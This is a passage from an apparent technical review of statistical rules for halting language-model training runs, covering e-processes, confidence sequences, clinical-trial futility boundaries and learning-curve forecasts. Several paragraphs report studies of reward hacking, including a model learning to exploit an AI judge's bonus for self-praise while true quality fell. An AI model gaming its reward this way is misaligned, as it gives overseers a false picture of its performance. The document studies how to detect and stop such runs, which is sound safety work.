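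The simulator had 64 processors and 200 jobs, and was run with five random seeds. About 80% of the jobs used reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the others used simpler methods that rarely overoptimize. Of the reinforcement learning jobs, 60% were "hacking" runs, whose true score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then dropped by 0.10 to 0.30 on a scale of about 0 to 1. The other 40% were "healthy" runs, whose true score rose until the end. The simulator scored each job after every 15% of its run, added random noise to every score, and hid the labels from the scheduler.

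EvalStop stopped 93 jobs on average, of which 98% were hacking runs (its *precision*). It stopped 99% of all hacking runs (its *recall*), with a false positive rate of 1.5%. Computation used after a job's peak fell from 34.5% of the total to 26.9%, and the average job finished 9% sooner. An alternative rule that stopped jobs when the training loss levelled off found only 38% of hacking runs, because the loss levels off in healthy runs too.

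The 1.5% false positive rate probably slightly understates how often the rule stops healthy reinforcement learning jobs. A crude comparison rule stopped every reinforcement learning job at a fixed point, so its false positive rate on those jobs should be 100%, but the listed rate was 64.5%. The listed rates therefore seem to include healthy jobs of the simpler kinds, which almost never trigger a stop. Among healthy reinforcement learning runs alone, the reported counts imply a rate a little above 2%.

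Zhang and colleagues then varied the conditions. More noise made the rule worse, but gradually:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

The example run's standard error of 0.016 is near the top of the table. With 100 comparisons per check, the standard error would be 0.05. Precision also stayed above 89% when the share of hacking runs varied from 20% to 80%.

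The results were more sensitive to k. A single decline stopped 127 jobs (one caption lists 160), three declines stopped 57, four stopped two and five stopped none. Jobs were scored after every 15% of the run and peaked past the halfway point, so there was seldom time for four declines before the end.

The interval between checks had a similar effect. Checking after every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computation, every 10% saved 15%, every 15% saved 10%, and every 20% saved 5%. Checking every 30% saved less than 1%, because a run has only three scores before it ends, and the first two usually come while the model is still improving. Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent evaluation can save more computation than it uses. In their simulator, a check takes one to five minutes of processor time, so this conclusion doesn't apply to human checks, which cost far more.

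They acknowledge that their curves are synthetic and that the main missing validation is replaying the rule on real training records. They also acknowledge that the noise is independent across checks, whereas real evaluation errors may persist from one check to the next. For a halting rule, the most important assumption is that healthy runs always improve.

### A run that stays flat

If a run's true performance stays constant and the noise at each check is independent, any three successive scores are equally likely to come in any of their six possible orders. Only one of those orders falls twice, so the probability of two successive declines is 1/6, or about 17%.

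For longer runs, we can count the orders of scores that avoid a double fall. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists these counts under *Number of permutations of n elements not containing the consecutive pattern 123*. Of the 120 possible orders of five scores, 70 avoid a double fall and 50 contain one, so the rule halts a flat run 50/120 = 42% of the time.

| Scores during the run | Orders without a double fall | Chance of halting a flat run |
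|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 of 6 | 17% |
| 5 | 70 of 120 | 42% |
| 6 (EvalStop's default schedule) | 349 of 720 | 52% |
| 19 (a check every 5% of the run) | 4.1% of all orders | 96% |

This result does not depend on the size of the noise. A team that collected 100,000 comparisons per check instead of 1,000 would make every score ten times as precise and still halt 42% of flat runs, because the rule uses only the order of the scores. Drifting errors make false halts more common. If each score's error is the previous one's plus a fresh random step, as might happen if evaluators slowly change their standards, each score is equally likely to rise or fall, whatever the previous change was. Three scores then fall twice in a row with probability 1/4, and five scores contain two consecutive falls with probability 1/2.

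The EvalStop simulation could not show this problem because it included no flat reinforcement learning runs. In its healthy runs, noise had to outweigh a real improvement twice in a row to trigger a stop. If the true score rises by just one standard deviation of the noise between checks, the chance of two consecutive drops in the measured score is 1.6%, about a tenth of the chance on a flat run. The low false positive rate therefore depends on the simulated curves as much as on the rule.

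The same assumption makes frequent checks look safer than they are. Tripling the number of checks cuts the improvement between consecutive scores to about a third, while the noise stays the same and the rule gets many more chances to stop a run. The published results for the 5% interval show a 24% saving in computation but give no false positive rate, so some of that saving may have come from stopping healthy runs early.

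Flat stretches are common in practice. Gao and colleagues' gold-score curve, for example, is nearly level around its peak. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against an AI judge that gave a bonus for a planted feature, such as self-praise in the answer. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. The rewarded score kept climbing, while the score without the bonus fell in some runs and levelled off in others. The exploitation took hold between steps 68 and 478, often gradually.

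Healthy runs don't improve on every measure either. When Wang and colleagues trained the same model on instruction-following without the planted bonus, its score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.7 to 33.3, but its score on Arena-Hard, a general test, fell from 10.3 to 8.5. These are single runs, so the small differences may be due to chance. Still, a platform monitoring Arena-Hard could have stopped a run that was doing what its owner wanted.

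Stopping a flat run can be reasonable, since more training may achieve nothing. But judging that a run is unlikely to improve requires different evidence from finding that training is doing harm. A plateau can also come before further improvement, and the rule saves the best-scoring checkpoint, whose score is partly luck. A team that wants to count declines should first try the rule on simulated flat runs with the same number of checks and the same noise as its own. If the rule would halt four in ten of them, the team can also require the latest score to be well below the reference, or use the CUSUM instead.

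## Rules that stay valid however often one looks

The rules so far assume that a team reads each check's result once, after a number of comparisons fixed in advance. In practice, a thousand comparisons arrive over a working day, and someone looks at the results before they are all in. If the first 300 look bad, the team faces pressure to halt at once. Someone may also propose buying 500 more if the result from the full thousand just misses the threshold. The early look and the extension are both extra tests on accumulating data, and error spending allows for extra tests only if the results don't influence their timing.

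An *e-process* avoids this problem, because its error guarantee holds no matter when people look or why they stop.

### Betting that the checkpoint will lose

The simplest e-process is a betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and bets before every comparison that the current checkpoint will lose to the reference. Let X be 1 if the checkpoint wins and 0 if it loses. After each comparison, the gambler's money is multiplied by

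1 + L(0.5 − X)

L is the size of the bet. It must lie between 0 and 2 so that the money never goes below zero, and the gambler must choose it before seeing the result. With L = 0.2, a loss for the checkpoint multiplies the money by 1.1 and a win multiplies it by 0.9. A tie counts as X = 0.5 and leaves the money unchanged.

If the checkpoint's true win rate is p, the multiplier averages 1 + L(0.5 − p). For a checkpoint that is no worse than the reference, p is at least 0.5, so the average multiplier is at most 1 whatever happened in earlier comparisons. No stopping rule can therefore raise the gambler's expected money above $1.

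*Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, turns this into an error rate. If the checkpoint is no worse than the reference,

P(the money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $20. If more than 5% of healthy checkpoints took the gambler to $20, they would contribute more than 0.05 × $20 = $1 to the average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. The average would then exceed $1, which is impossible. A team that halts at 20 therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, even if it looks after every comparison and sets no limit on how many it collects.

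The logarithm of the money shows how fast the evidence builds up. With L = 0.2 and a true win rate of 45%, it grows on average by

0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.0050

per comparison. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, reaching 20 takes about 600 comparisons. With L = 0.4 and a true win rate of 40%, the growth is 0.0201 and the process needs only about 150.

Those bets are best for falls of exactly that size. For a fall of δ, the growth is roughly Lδ − L²/8, which is largest at L = 4δ and negative if δ is less than L/8. A bet of 0.2 therefore shrinks the process in the long run unless the fall is bigger than about 2.5 points. If the win rate has dropped only to 48%, the process drifts downwards and may never reach 20. A bet of 0.08 would suit that fall, but would take about 3,700 comparisons to reach 20.

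A team that doesn't know how large a fall to expect can put 50 cents on each of two bets and track the total, which is still an e-process. If the win rate has dropped to 45%, splitting the dollar delays the halt by at most about 140 comparisons, the time the better bet takes to double. The team can also adjust L along the way, as long as it uses only past results.

### Confidence sequences

A team can use an e-process to decide when to halt, but not to estimate how far performance has fallen. The matching estimate is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one after each comparison. With at least 95% probability, all of them contain the true win rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has that guarantee only at a single sample size chosen in advance.

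In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain how to build a confidence interval that stays valid however often the team checks it. For every possible win rate, a separate gambler starts with $1 and bets that this value is wrong. When a gambler reaches $20, the team crosses out that value, and the remaining values form the interval. By Ville's inequality, the team has at most a 5% chance of ever crossing out the true win rate.

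A standard formula avoids running all those games. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, uses a slightly wider version of it. For n comparisons, the exact half-width is

√[ (n/4 + ρ) × (2 ln 20 + ln(1 + n/(4ρ))) ] / n

The constant ρ, fixed in advance, sets the sample size at which the sequence is most efficient. A value of 31 suits about 1,000 comparisons.

| Comparisons | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence |
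|---|---|---|
| 250 | ±6.2 points | ±10.3 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±6.9 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±4.8 |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±3.4 |
| 4,000 | ±1.5 | ±2.5 |

Suppose the current checkpoint has won 47% of 1,000 comparisons, and the confidence sequence runs from 42.2% to 51.8%. That isn't enough evidence to halt the run, but it doesn't show that performance has held steady either, since a fall of seven points is still possible.

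### What flexibility costs

The next table compares a fixed test of 620 comparisons with a betting process that uses L = 0.2 and runs for at most 870. Both have a false alarm rate of at most about 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45%.

| True win rate | Fixed test: chance of halting | Betting process: chance of halting | Betting process: average comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 4% | 850 |
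| 48% | 26% | 22% | 780 |
| 45% | 80% | 80% | 500 |
| 40% | over 99% | over 99% | 200 |

The team has to plan for 40% more comparisons and will use nearly all of them unless performance has clearly fallen.

Published comparisons can look much better or worse than this, depending on which row they describe. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) gives an example with a real effect, in which a fixed test needs 2,676 observations and a sequential one stops after 1,806 on average. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) counts the maximum sample instead, and reports that existing methods often need nearly twice as many observations to match a fixed test's power. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) found that Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries with 20 analyses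 had more power against small effects but did not control the error rate in its experiments.

Sequential tests also detect an effect less often when its size is not known in advance. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives an example in which a fixed test on 100 observations detects an effect of 0.3 standard deviations 91% of the time. The most popular sequential test detects it 79% of the time if the size is known in advance, and 47% if the size has to be estimated along the way.

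Koning and van Meer argue that a team can check results during a test without giving anything up. Their method starts from an ordinary planned test. At any moment, the team can calculate the probability that this test will end in a halt, assuming that the remaining comparisons are coin flips. If the model is as good as the reference, that probability doesn't tend to rise or fall, so the team can check it as often as it likes. At the end, it gives exactly the planned test's verdict. But it seldom reaches 100% before then, so the team can rarely halt early based on it alone.

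A team can replace the rest of an interrupted check with a new test. Suppose it plans to halt if the current checkpoint wins 463 or fewer of 1,000 comparisons, which has a false alarm rate of about 1%. The evaluators leave after 600 comparisons, of which the checkpoint has won 270. The team would now halt if the checkpoint won 193 or fewer of the last 400, which an equally good model would do about 26% of the time. Koning and van Meer prove that the team can use this 26% as the significance level of a new test. It could hire other evaluators and halt if the checkpoint wins 94 or fewer of 200 fresh comparisons, which an equally good model would do 22% of the time. The false alarm rate for the whole check stays at about 1%.

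The choice between the betting process and the fixed test depends mostly on how large declines tend to be. With the earlier figures of $5 per comparison and $10,000 per wasted hour of training, the betting process costs about $1,150 more than the fixed test when the model is healthy. With 30 raters working at once, it detects a fall to 40% more than two hours sooner. This saves about $23,000, which justifies the extra cost even if such a fall happens at only one check in ten, the rate assumed earlier. It detects a fall to 45% only about 40 minutes sooner, and at that size of decline the fixed test is cheaper overall.

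A preset schedule is also better when the evaluators return all their results together, since nobody can act on the first 200 comparisons if they arrive with the other 800. The betting process suits a run with no planned end, or a model that is learning from live users, where each hour of delay in halting matters.

### When the model changes between checks

An e-process can continue across several checkpoints and keep its error guarantee, because the average multiplier stays at or below 1 as long as each checkpoint is no worse than the reference when evaluators judge it. But if the e-process then reaches 20, that is evidence only that some checkpoint was worse than the reference, and it may not be the current one.

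A bigger problem is that early success can shrink the process so much that later evidence of a decline has little effect. In the earlier run, the checkpoints won 520, 550, 560, 510 and 460 of their 1,000 comparisons against the starting model. With L = 0.2, the process is down to about 10⁻²¹ after four checks, so multiplying it by 20 after the fifth makes no practical difference. Pooling had the same problem, which CUSUM avoids.

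Restarting the process at $1 for each check fixes this, and a new process at the fifth check would just reach the threshold of 20. However, the five processes then have to split the 5% error rate, as separate tests do. At 1% each, the threshold rises to 100, and the fifth check no longer triggers a halt. After 1,000 comparisons, the process is above 100 only if the checkpoint has won 452 or fewer, whereas the fixed test halts at 463 or fewer.

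Alternatively, the team can start a new process at each check and keep the old ones running. It averages all five, counting any that haven't started as 1, and halts when the average reaches 20. The average is an e-process, so the 5% limit on false alarms holds for the whole run. This works well for slow declines. In the earlier run with 490, 480, 475 and 470 wins, processes with L = 0.1 stand at about 33, 43, 20 and 6 after the fourth check. With the unstarted fifth, they average 20.5, so the rule halts the run at the same check as CUSUM. In the run that ended with 460 wins, the average reaches only about 3.5, so the rule doesn't halt training, while CUSUM and the fixed test both do. For a short run with planned checks, the simpler rules are still better.

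If nobody knows how many checks there will be, the team needs shares of the error budget that add up to 5% however long the run lasts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, give the kth round

α_k = 0.05 × 6 / (π²k²)

The first check gets 3.0%, the fifth 0.12% and the twentieth 0.008%. Sengupta's schedule, which divides by k × log²(k + 1) instead of k², gives similar figures. Sengupta warns that a natural-looking version without the right constant would use 1.69 times the budget. Both schedules use most of the budget at the first check, when a fine-tuned model has had the least time to overoptimize. If the team can put even a rough limit on the number of checks, equal shares will usually work better.

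### Choosing questions as the results arrive

Several papers from 2026 apply these methods to language models, but none monitored a model while training was changing its weights. Two of them tried to reduce the amount of grading by choosing each question based on earlier results.

*CELEUS* (2026) describes a method for estimating a finished model's error rate on a large pool of questions. A smaller model first predicts the error on every question. The method then picks questions one at a time, favouring those where the prediction is likely to be wrong, and measures the difference between the prediction and the graded result. It divides each difference by the probability of picking that question, so that favouring some questions doesn't bias the estimate. It stops when the confidence interval is five points wide.

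The tests used three benchmarks and target models including Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. On MMLU, a pool of 115,700 exam questions, CELEUS needed a median of 3,242 graded answers, compared with 8,144 for an ordinary e-process that picked questions at random. Across the three benchmarks, CELEUS needed 54–62% fewer graded answers. A version that picked questions at random and made no predictions needed 37–46% fewer, so much of the gain comes from simpler features, such as never grading the same question twice.

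In a separate simulation, intervals from an earlier method called Cer-Eval missed the true value 16.1% of the time, instead of the stated 5%. Cer-Eval used the same graded answers to regroup the questions and to calculate the interval. Intervals from CELEUS missed the true value 2.1% of the time.

Hsu and Shekhar were less successful with adaptive selection. They used the records of earlier models to predict which of 500 questions a new model would get right, and simulated the new model's answers in five scenarios. No selection rule was best in all five, and random selection was often competitive. When a method rarely picks certain questions, a single one of them can change the estimate a lot, so the bets have to be small and evidence builds slowly.

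The intervals also narrowed more slowly when the new model was unlike the earlier ones. This is a concern for monitoring because predictions based on early checkpoints will probably get worse as a run overoptimizes. The error guarantee would still hold, but the savings would shrink just when the team needed them. The guarantee in CELEUS also assumes that the model is fixed before anyone draws the questions, which is another reason to use new prompts at every check.

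### Systems that edit themselves

The other papers study AI agents that improve by rewriting their own instructions. The agent proposes an edit, a test compares the edited version with the current one, and the agent keeps the edit if it passes. This is similar to checking a checkpoint against a reference, but the test is for improvement instead of harm.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses almost exactly the betting game above. The money grows by 50% whenever only the edited version gets a question right, and halves whenever only the current version does. The agent accepts the edit if the money reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins.

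ZayxShawn tested this on small Qwen2.5 models with 40 practice questions, mostly in mathematics. When no real improvement was available, the usual rule of keeping any edit that raised the score accepted 13–21 edits per run, of which 72–100% were false improvements, and the weakest agent lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted almost nothing. In another test, with one large improvement hidden among useless edits, PACE accepted only that improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations than the usual rule. But when the true gain was smaller, about 18 points, PACE captured only 14 of those points. Its 5% error rate applies to each edit separately, so an agent that tries hundreds of useless edits could still accept several.

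BranchCert, a method from Wang and colleagues, controls the error over the whole series of rounds. In their main experiment, repeated six times, Qwen3.5-9B rewrote its own system prompt over eight rounds. Each round compared eight new prompts with the current one on 1,500 mathematics questions and 1,500 general-knowledge questions. To qualify, a prompt had to gain at least two points in mathematics without losing more than two in general knowledge. BranchCert grades answers in a random order and stops as soon as its confidence sequences show that a prompt qualifies or that none does.

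BranchCert used an average of 19.4% of the scores to reach a verdict, and made no mistakes in 384 replays of the recorded rounds. No new prompt qualified in 41 of the 48 rounds. A common shortcut is to accept the first prompt that does better on three mathematics questions and no worse on a few control questions. This shortcut accepted an unqualified prompt 57.8% of the time.

Two details of BranchCert apply to checkpoints. It grades the current prompt's answers once and reuses the grades for all eight comparisons, which a team could copy if it grades answers separately rather than side by side. The random order is also essential, since a fixed order made 20.8% of the verdicts wrong on a set of public benchmark results. A team that lets evaluators start with the easy prompts, or with one subject, could lose its guarantee.

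Sengupta's system comes closest to the problem of a failing proxy. A small learned preference model scores strategies for fixing software, and an e-process monitors how far those scores drift from a fixed anchor. If the evidence of drift crosses a threshold, the system rejects the update and keeps the last safe version. In principle, a team could monitor a reward model in the same way, with human preferences as the anchor. In the reported runs, however, the anchor was a neutral default that treated all strategies as equal, so the e-process could detect only a departure from neutrality. The language model's weights stayed frozen, and Sengupta describes the guarantee for the complete feedback loop as a conjecture.

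Each configuration of the system was run once on 52 software problems. With GPT-5.5, the version with only the preference-learning component solved 34, and a control with all components switched off solved 29. That difference is probably not meaningful, because another configuration that accepted none of its proposed edits, and so was effectively the control again, solved 36.

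## Stopping a run that will probably miss its goal

Suppose the team behind the example run wants its final checkpoint to win 57% of comparisons with the starting model. At the third of five checks, the current checkpoint wins 51%. A harm boundary wouldn't stop training, because the model isn't worse than it was at the start. But two-fifths of the budget is still unspent, and the model may not gain the six points it still needs.

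Statisticians call it stopping for *futility* when a run is halted because it will probably miss its goal. This requires a forecast of the final result instead of evidence of a decline. According to *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, a good futility boundary is likely to stop a trial early if the treatment doesn't work and unlikely to stop it if it does.

### Conditional power

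*Conditional power* is the probability that a trial will end with a significant benefit, given the results so far and an assumption about the data still to come. Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, give the formula:

CP = Φ( [√t × Z + θ(1 − t) − 1.96] / √(1 − t) )

Here t is the share of the planned data collected so far, Z is the current z-score, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative probability, as before. The constant θ is the average final z-score if the effect has the assumed size. The existing data contribute √t × Z to the final z-score. The remaining data contribute θ(1 − t) on average, with a standard deviation of √(1 − t).

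In a trial that is halfway through with a z-score of 0.5, the existing data contribute 0.35 to the final z-score, so the remaining data must contribute 1.61 for it to reach 1.96. If the present trend continues, θ is 0.5/√0.5 = 0.71 and the remaining data will contribute only 0.35 on average. Conditional power is Φ(−1.77), or about 4%. If the investigators planned the trial with 80% power, the planned effect gives θ = 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. The remaining data will contribute 1.40 on average, and conditional power is Φ(−0.29), or just under 39%.

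The two answers differ widely because half a trial gives only an imprecise estimate of the effect. The estimate of 0.71 has a standard error of 1.41, so the planned value of 2.80 is only 1.5 standard errors away. A team that stops when conditional power drops below 20%, a common threshold, would stop under one assumption and continue under the other. It therefore has to choose the assumption before seeing any results. Trial reports often omit this choice. In *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*, two-thirds of the studies claimed futility without any statistical details. Eleven gave a value for conditional power, and only two of those stated the assumption behind it.

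### Which effect to assume

Ortega‐Villa and colleagues recommend using the planned effect in the main calculation of conditional power, because early trends are unreliable. In a trial designed for 90% power, stopping whenever conditional power under the current trend is below 20% at any of six looks reduces the trial's power to 69%. With the planned effect, the same threshold keeps power at 87.5% or higher, even with continuous monitoring.

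LUME-Lung 2, a trial of the lung-cancer drug nintedanib, shows how stopping a trial that seems likely to fail can be a mistake. In March 2011 its monitoring board recommended stopping enrolment because conditional power was 10% under the current trend. Conditional power would have been 62% under the planned effect. A year later, the investigators analysed the 713 patients already enrolled and found that the drug significantly delayed the disease's progression (p = 0.0435). Chance may not fully explain the different results, since the interim analysis relied on the trial doctors' own assessments and the final one on a central review.

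Assuming the planned effect can let a futile run continue too long, whereas assuming the current trend can stop a successful one too early. Edwards, Walters and Julious (2023), in *A retrospective analysis of conditional power assumptions in clinical trials*, recalculated conditional power throughout 14 finished trials with 21 outcomes in total. With a 10% threshold, calculations based on the current trend would have stopped almost all the eventually successful trials before 30% of the data were in. When they altered the data to remove any treatment effect, calculations based on the planned effect stopped none of the trials with continuous outcomes until 67% of the way through. Planned effects are also usually too optimistic. Edwards and colleagues cite a review of 107 publicly funded UK trials in which the median target was 0.30 standard deviations and the median result was 0.11.

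They suggest a compromise, which is to assume an effect at the optimistic end of a confidence interval around the current estimate. Another is *predictive power*, which averages conditional power over all the plausible effects, weighting each by its probability given the data and any earlier beliefs. For the trial above, the choices give:

| Assumption about the remaining data | Chance of success |
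|---|---|
| Present trend continues | 4% |
| Predictive power, no earlier beliefs | 11% |
| Predictive power, moderate belief in the plan (θ = 2.8 ± 1) | 25% |
| Upper end of an 80% confidence interval | 31% |
| Planned effect | 39% |

Predictive power is probably the best choice for a training run, because using it requires the team to write down how much they trust their plan.

*Beta spending* removes the need to choose a threshold for conditional power. Beta is the probability of missing a real effect of the planned size. The team decides how much of it to use by each look, as it does with the probability of a false alarm when it sets a harm boundary. ACTIV-1, a trial of Covid-19 treatments, set beta at 15%, and its spending function allotted about 27% of that by the halfway point. Spending beta faster stops hopeless trials sooner but requires more data to keep the same power. In an example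 with four looks, Ortega-Villa and colleagues found that an aggressive function needed about 34% more patients than a cautious one.

### Binding and non-binding boundaries

A *binding* futility boundary requires the investigators to stop when the results cross it. A *non-binding* one lets them continue without raising the false-positive rate above the planned level.

A useless treatment can produce a false positive only by crossing the threshold for success, and stopping early for futility removes some of its chances to cross it. Suppose a trial has a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, with a final threshold of 1.96, and stops halfway if the z-score is below 1. The false-positive rate falls to about 2.0% if the investigators always follow this rule, and rises no higher than 2.5% if they ignore it.

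With a binding boundary, investigators can use that reduction in the error rate to lower the final threshold for success to about 1.85. This brings the error rate back up to 2.5%, provided they always stop when the boundary requires it. If they lower the threshold and then ignore the boundary, the rate rises to 3.2%. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues advise against lowering the threshold this way, because boards weigh many other factors and seldom treat futility rules as absolute.

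A malaria trial in Kenya used a non-binding boundary. *Evaluation of the protective efficacy of a spatial repellent* (Ochomo, Gimnig and colleagues, 2022) describes the protocol, which assigned 60 village clusters to receive either a sheet that releases mosquito repellent or a placebo. The investigators hoped to cut the rate of first malaria infections by 30%. They planned one interim analysis after 528 infections, half the expected total. If the one-sided p-value was above 0.345, the sponsor could stop for futility but could also continue for other reasons.

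That p-value corresponds to a z-score of 0.40. A result on the boundary has a conditional power of about 6% under the current trend, using the formula above and the trial's own final threshold. A useless repellent would cross the boundary about 65% of the time, because its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

A fine-tuning team should also make its futility boundary non-binding, so that it may continue a run after a futility warning. If the last check uses fresh comparisons and a fixed threshold, continuing can't make a model with no real gain more likely to pass, but extending the run beyond its planned end and testing again would.

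### Forecasting from a learning curve

The trial formula doesn't apply directly to fine-tuning. It assumes a constant effect, whereas a model's gains can start slowly, speed up and level off. It also pools early data with later data, but the model changes during training, so earlier checks are useful only for estimating its trend.

The forecast therefore has to come from a learning curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted this one to runs on mathematics problems:

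R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a run starts at a 50% win rate, with A = 62%, C_mid = 15 hours and B = 1.5. The win rate is 54.2% after 10 hours and 57.3% after 20. A straight line through those two points reaches 66% at 50 hours, but the curve reaches only 60.3%.

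Khatri and colleagues usually fitted the curve to the first half of a run and then trained for longer to test it. In their largest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, the curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the score levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a perfect score of 1.0. Repeating a smaller run three times moved the estimated ceiling by up to 0.015, so they suggest an error margin of 0.02.

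Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested such forecasts on tasks outside the training data. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs and extended both to step 350. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but much less so for coding and planning. They also compared the curve above, which has a ceiling, with a simpler one in which the score keeps rising in proportion to the logarithm of computation. The two were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the simpler curve did better on the run trained only on mathematics, while the curve with a ceiling did better on the run that added coding. A close fit to the early steps is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is right.

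There are too few human checks for this method. The largest fit in Khatri's paper used about 75 measurements, each based on 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems. The example run has three checks by the time the team considers stopping, and the curve has three unknown constants even if R₀ is known. A team could instead fit the curve to a frequent automatic test and use the human checks to see whether true performance keeps pace. It should treat the forecast as optimistic, because the curve can't turn downwards and so can't predict overoptimization. In some of Khatri's runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while the held-out score kept improving.

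The forecast then gives a version of predictive power. Suppose the forecast final win rate is 55%, with a standard error of 2 points, and the goal is an observed 57%. The last check adds a standard error of 1.6 points, so the combined standard error is √(2² + 1.6²), or about 2.6 points. The chance of reaching the goal is Φ(−2/2.6), or about 22%. A team that ignored the forecast's error would calculate a chance of 10%.

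The team can use costs to set the threshold. Finishing the run takes 20 more hours at $10,000 an hour and two checks at $5,000 each, or $210,000 in total. If reaching the goal is worth $1.4 million more than missing it, the team should continue if the chance of reaching it is above 15%. In this case, ignoring the uncertainty in the forecast would reverse the decision. The calculation slightly undervalues continuing, because the team can reconsider after the next check. This rule is a proposal based on an analogy with trials.

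### Stopping weak configurations early

Developers already use crude futility rules when they search for good training settings, such as the learning rate. They try many configurations and abandon bad ones early to leave time for others.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, stop a trial run if any of these conditions holds for five training steps in a row:

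- KL divergence grows by more than 15%.
- The training reward falls by more than 10%.
- The training reward stays at zero.

If each change is measured from the previous step, a run is stopped only if KL divergence doubles within five steps or the reward drops by about 41%. These thresholds are strict to avoid stopping promising configurations.

On a set of school mathematics problems, the average trial took 0.59 hours, compared with 8.8 hours for a random search that trained every configuration in full, a speed-up of 14.9 times. Most of the speed-up probably comes from testing settings on a model of about half a billion parameters instead of the 7-billion-parameter target. The method also saves partly trained models and resumes training them later. Chen and colleagues don't report how much time early stopping saved by itself, but within the same 48-hour budget, the full method found settings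 that gave 88.17% accuracy, compared with 86.35% without early stopping.

These rules suit a search over many configurations better than a single important run, because wrongly dropping one configuration out of dozens usually loses little. The rules monitor only the proxy reward and KL divergence, so they catch collapsing runs but would not stop an overoptimized model whose proxy reward was climbing steadily.

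Even in a search, the wrong configuration can look better early on. Khatri and colleagues found that allowing longer answers (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) slowed early progress but led to a higher final score, as did using larger batches. Comparing forecast ceilings is therefore safer than comparing current scores.

### Runs that improve after a plateau

It is hard to find cases of developers abandoning a run that would have recovered, because a stopped run leaves no record of what it would have done. But some runs that developers let continue show what would have been lost under a rule that stopped runs too soon.

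Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming puzzles in an invented language. Before this training, the model solved none of them, even with 128 attempts at each. The researchers first rewarded the model for each test that its program passed. It improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with almost no complete solutions. They then rewarded only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs did so, and then the success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

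A learning curve fitted during those 450 steps would have shown almost no chance of success. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for such plateaus. On long problems, a model that can't yet get every step right earns rewards only through lucky guesses, and it learns little from them. It can still improve in ways the reward doesn't show, until correct solutions become common enough to reinforce.

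More training doesn't always help, though. When Sun and colleagues skipped the partial-credit stage and rewarded only complete solutions from the start, training stagnated. Their algorithm learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so it can't learn when every answer scores zero. More time may be enough if a run occasionally succeeds, but a run that never succeeds needs a different reward or easier problems.

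Five steps are too few to tell these apart. Sun and colleagues' usual batch was 768 answers per step. If one answer in 1,000 succeeded, about 46% of steps would have no successes, and five such steps in a row would almost certainly occur somewhere in a 450-step plateau. Chen's zero-reward rule would then have ended the run before the jump. Requiring 20 such steps in a row would almost eliminate that risk, but if only one answer in 10,000 succeeded, even the longer rule would almost certainly stop the run. When success starts out this rare, a team should not apply any futility rule until the run reaches a minimum length, based on earlier runs of the same kind if it has them.

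## Automatic warnings between human evaluations

In the example run, human checks are 10 hours apart and results can take another day to arrive. In the meantime, the training software logs the proxy reward, the KL divergence and the length of the answers at every step, with almost no extra computation. A team could use numbers like these to bring a human check forward, or to halt the run without one.

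Falling true performance is hard to detect while the proxy reward is climbing, because the proxy reward then gives no warning. In the EvalStop simulation, the training loss also failed to reveal the decline in most such runs.

### A limit on KL divergence

The simplest automatic rule stops the run when KL divergence reaches a preset limit. This bounds how much the model's behaviour can have changed. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the share of answers with any given property can differ from its share in the starting model by at most

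√(KL / 2)

where KL is the divergence per whole answer. At a divergence of 0.02, correct answers can't have become more than 10 percentage points rarer, whatever the model was trained on. But the guarantee disappears quickly. A model that starts out right 70% of the time could be wrong every time at a divergence of only 1.2. The worked example of the Gao curve peaked at 55, so a limit low enough to rule out serious harm would end most runs almost as soon as they began.

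(The bound also suggests that the divergence below 0.01 in the legal-reasoning run was a per-token figure. Two checkpoints that close to the starting model, measured per answer, could differ in accuracy by at most 14 points. The measured fall was 17 points, though on only 84 questions.)

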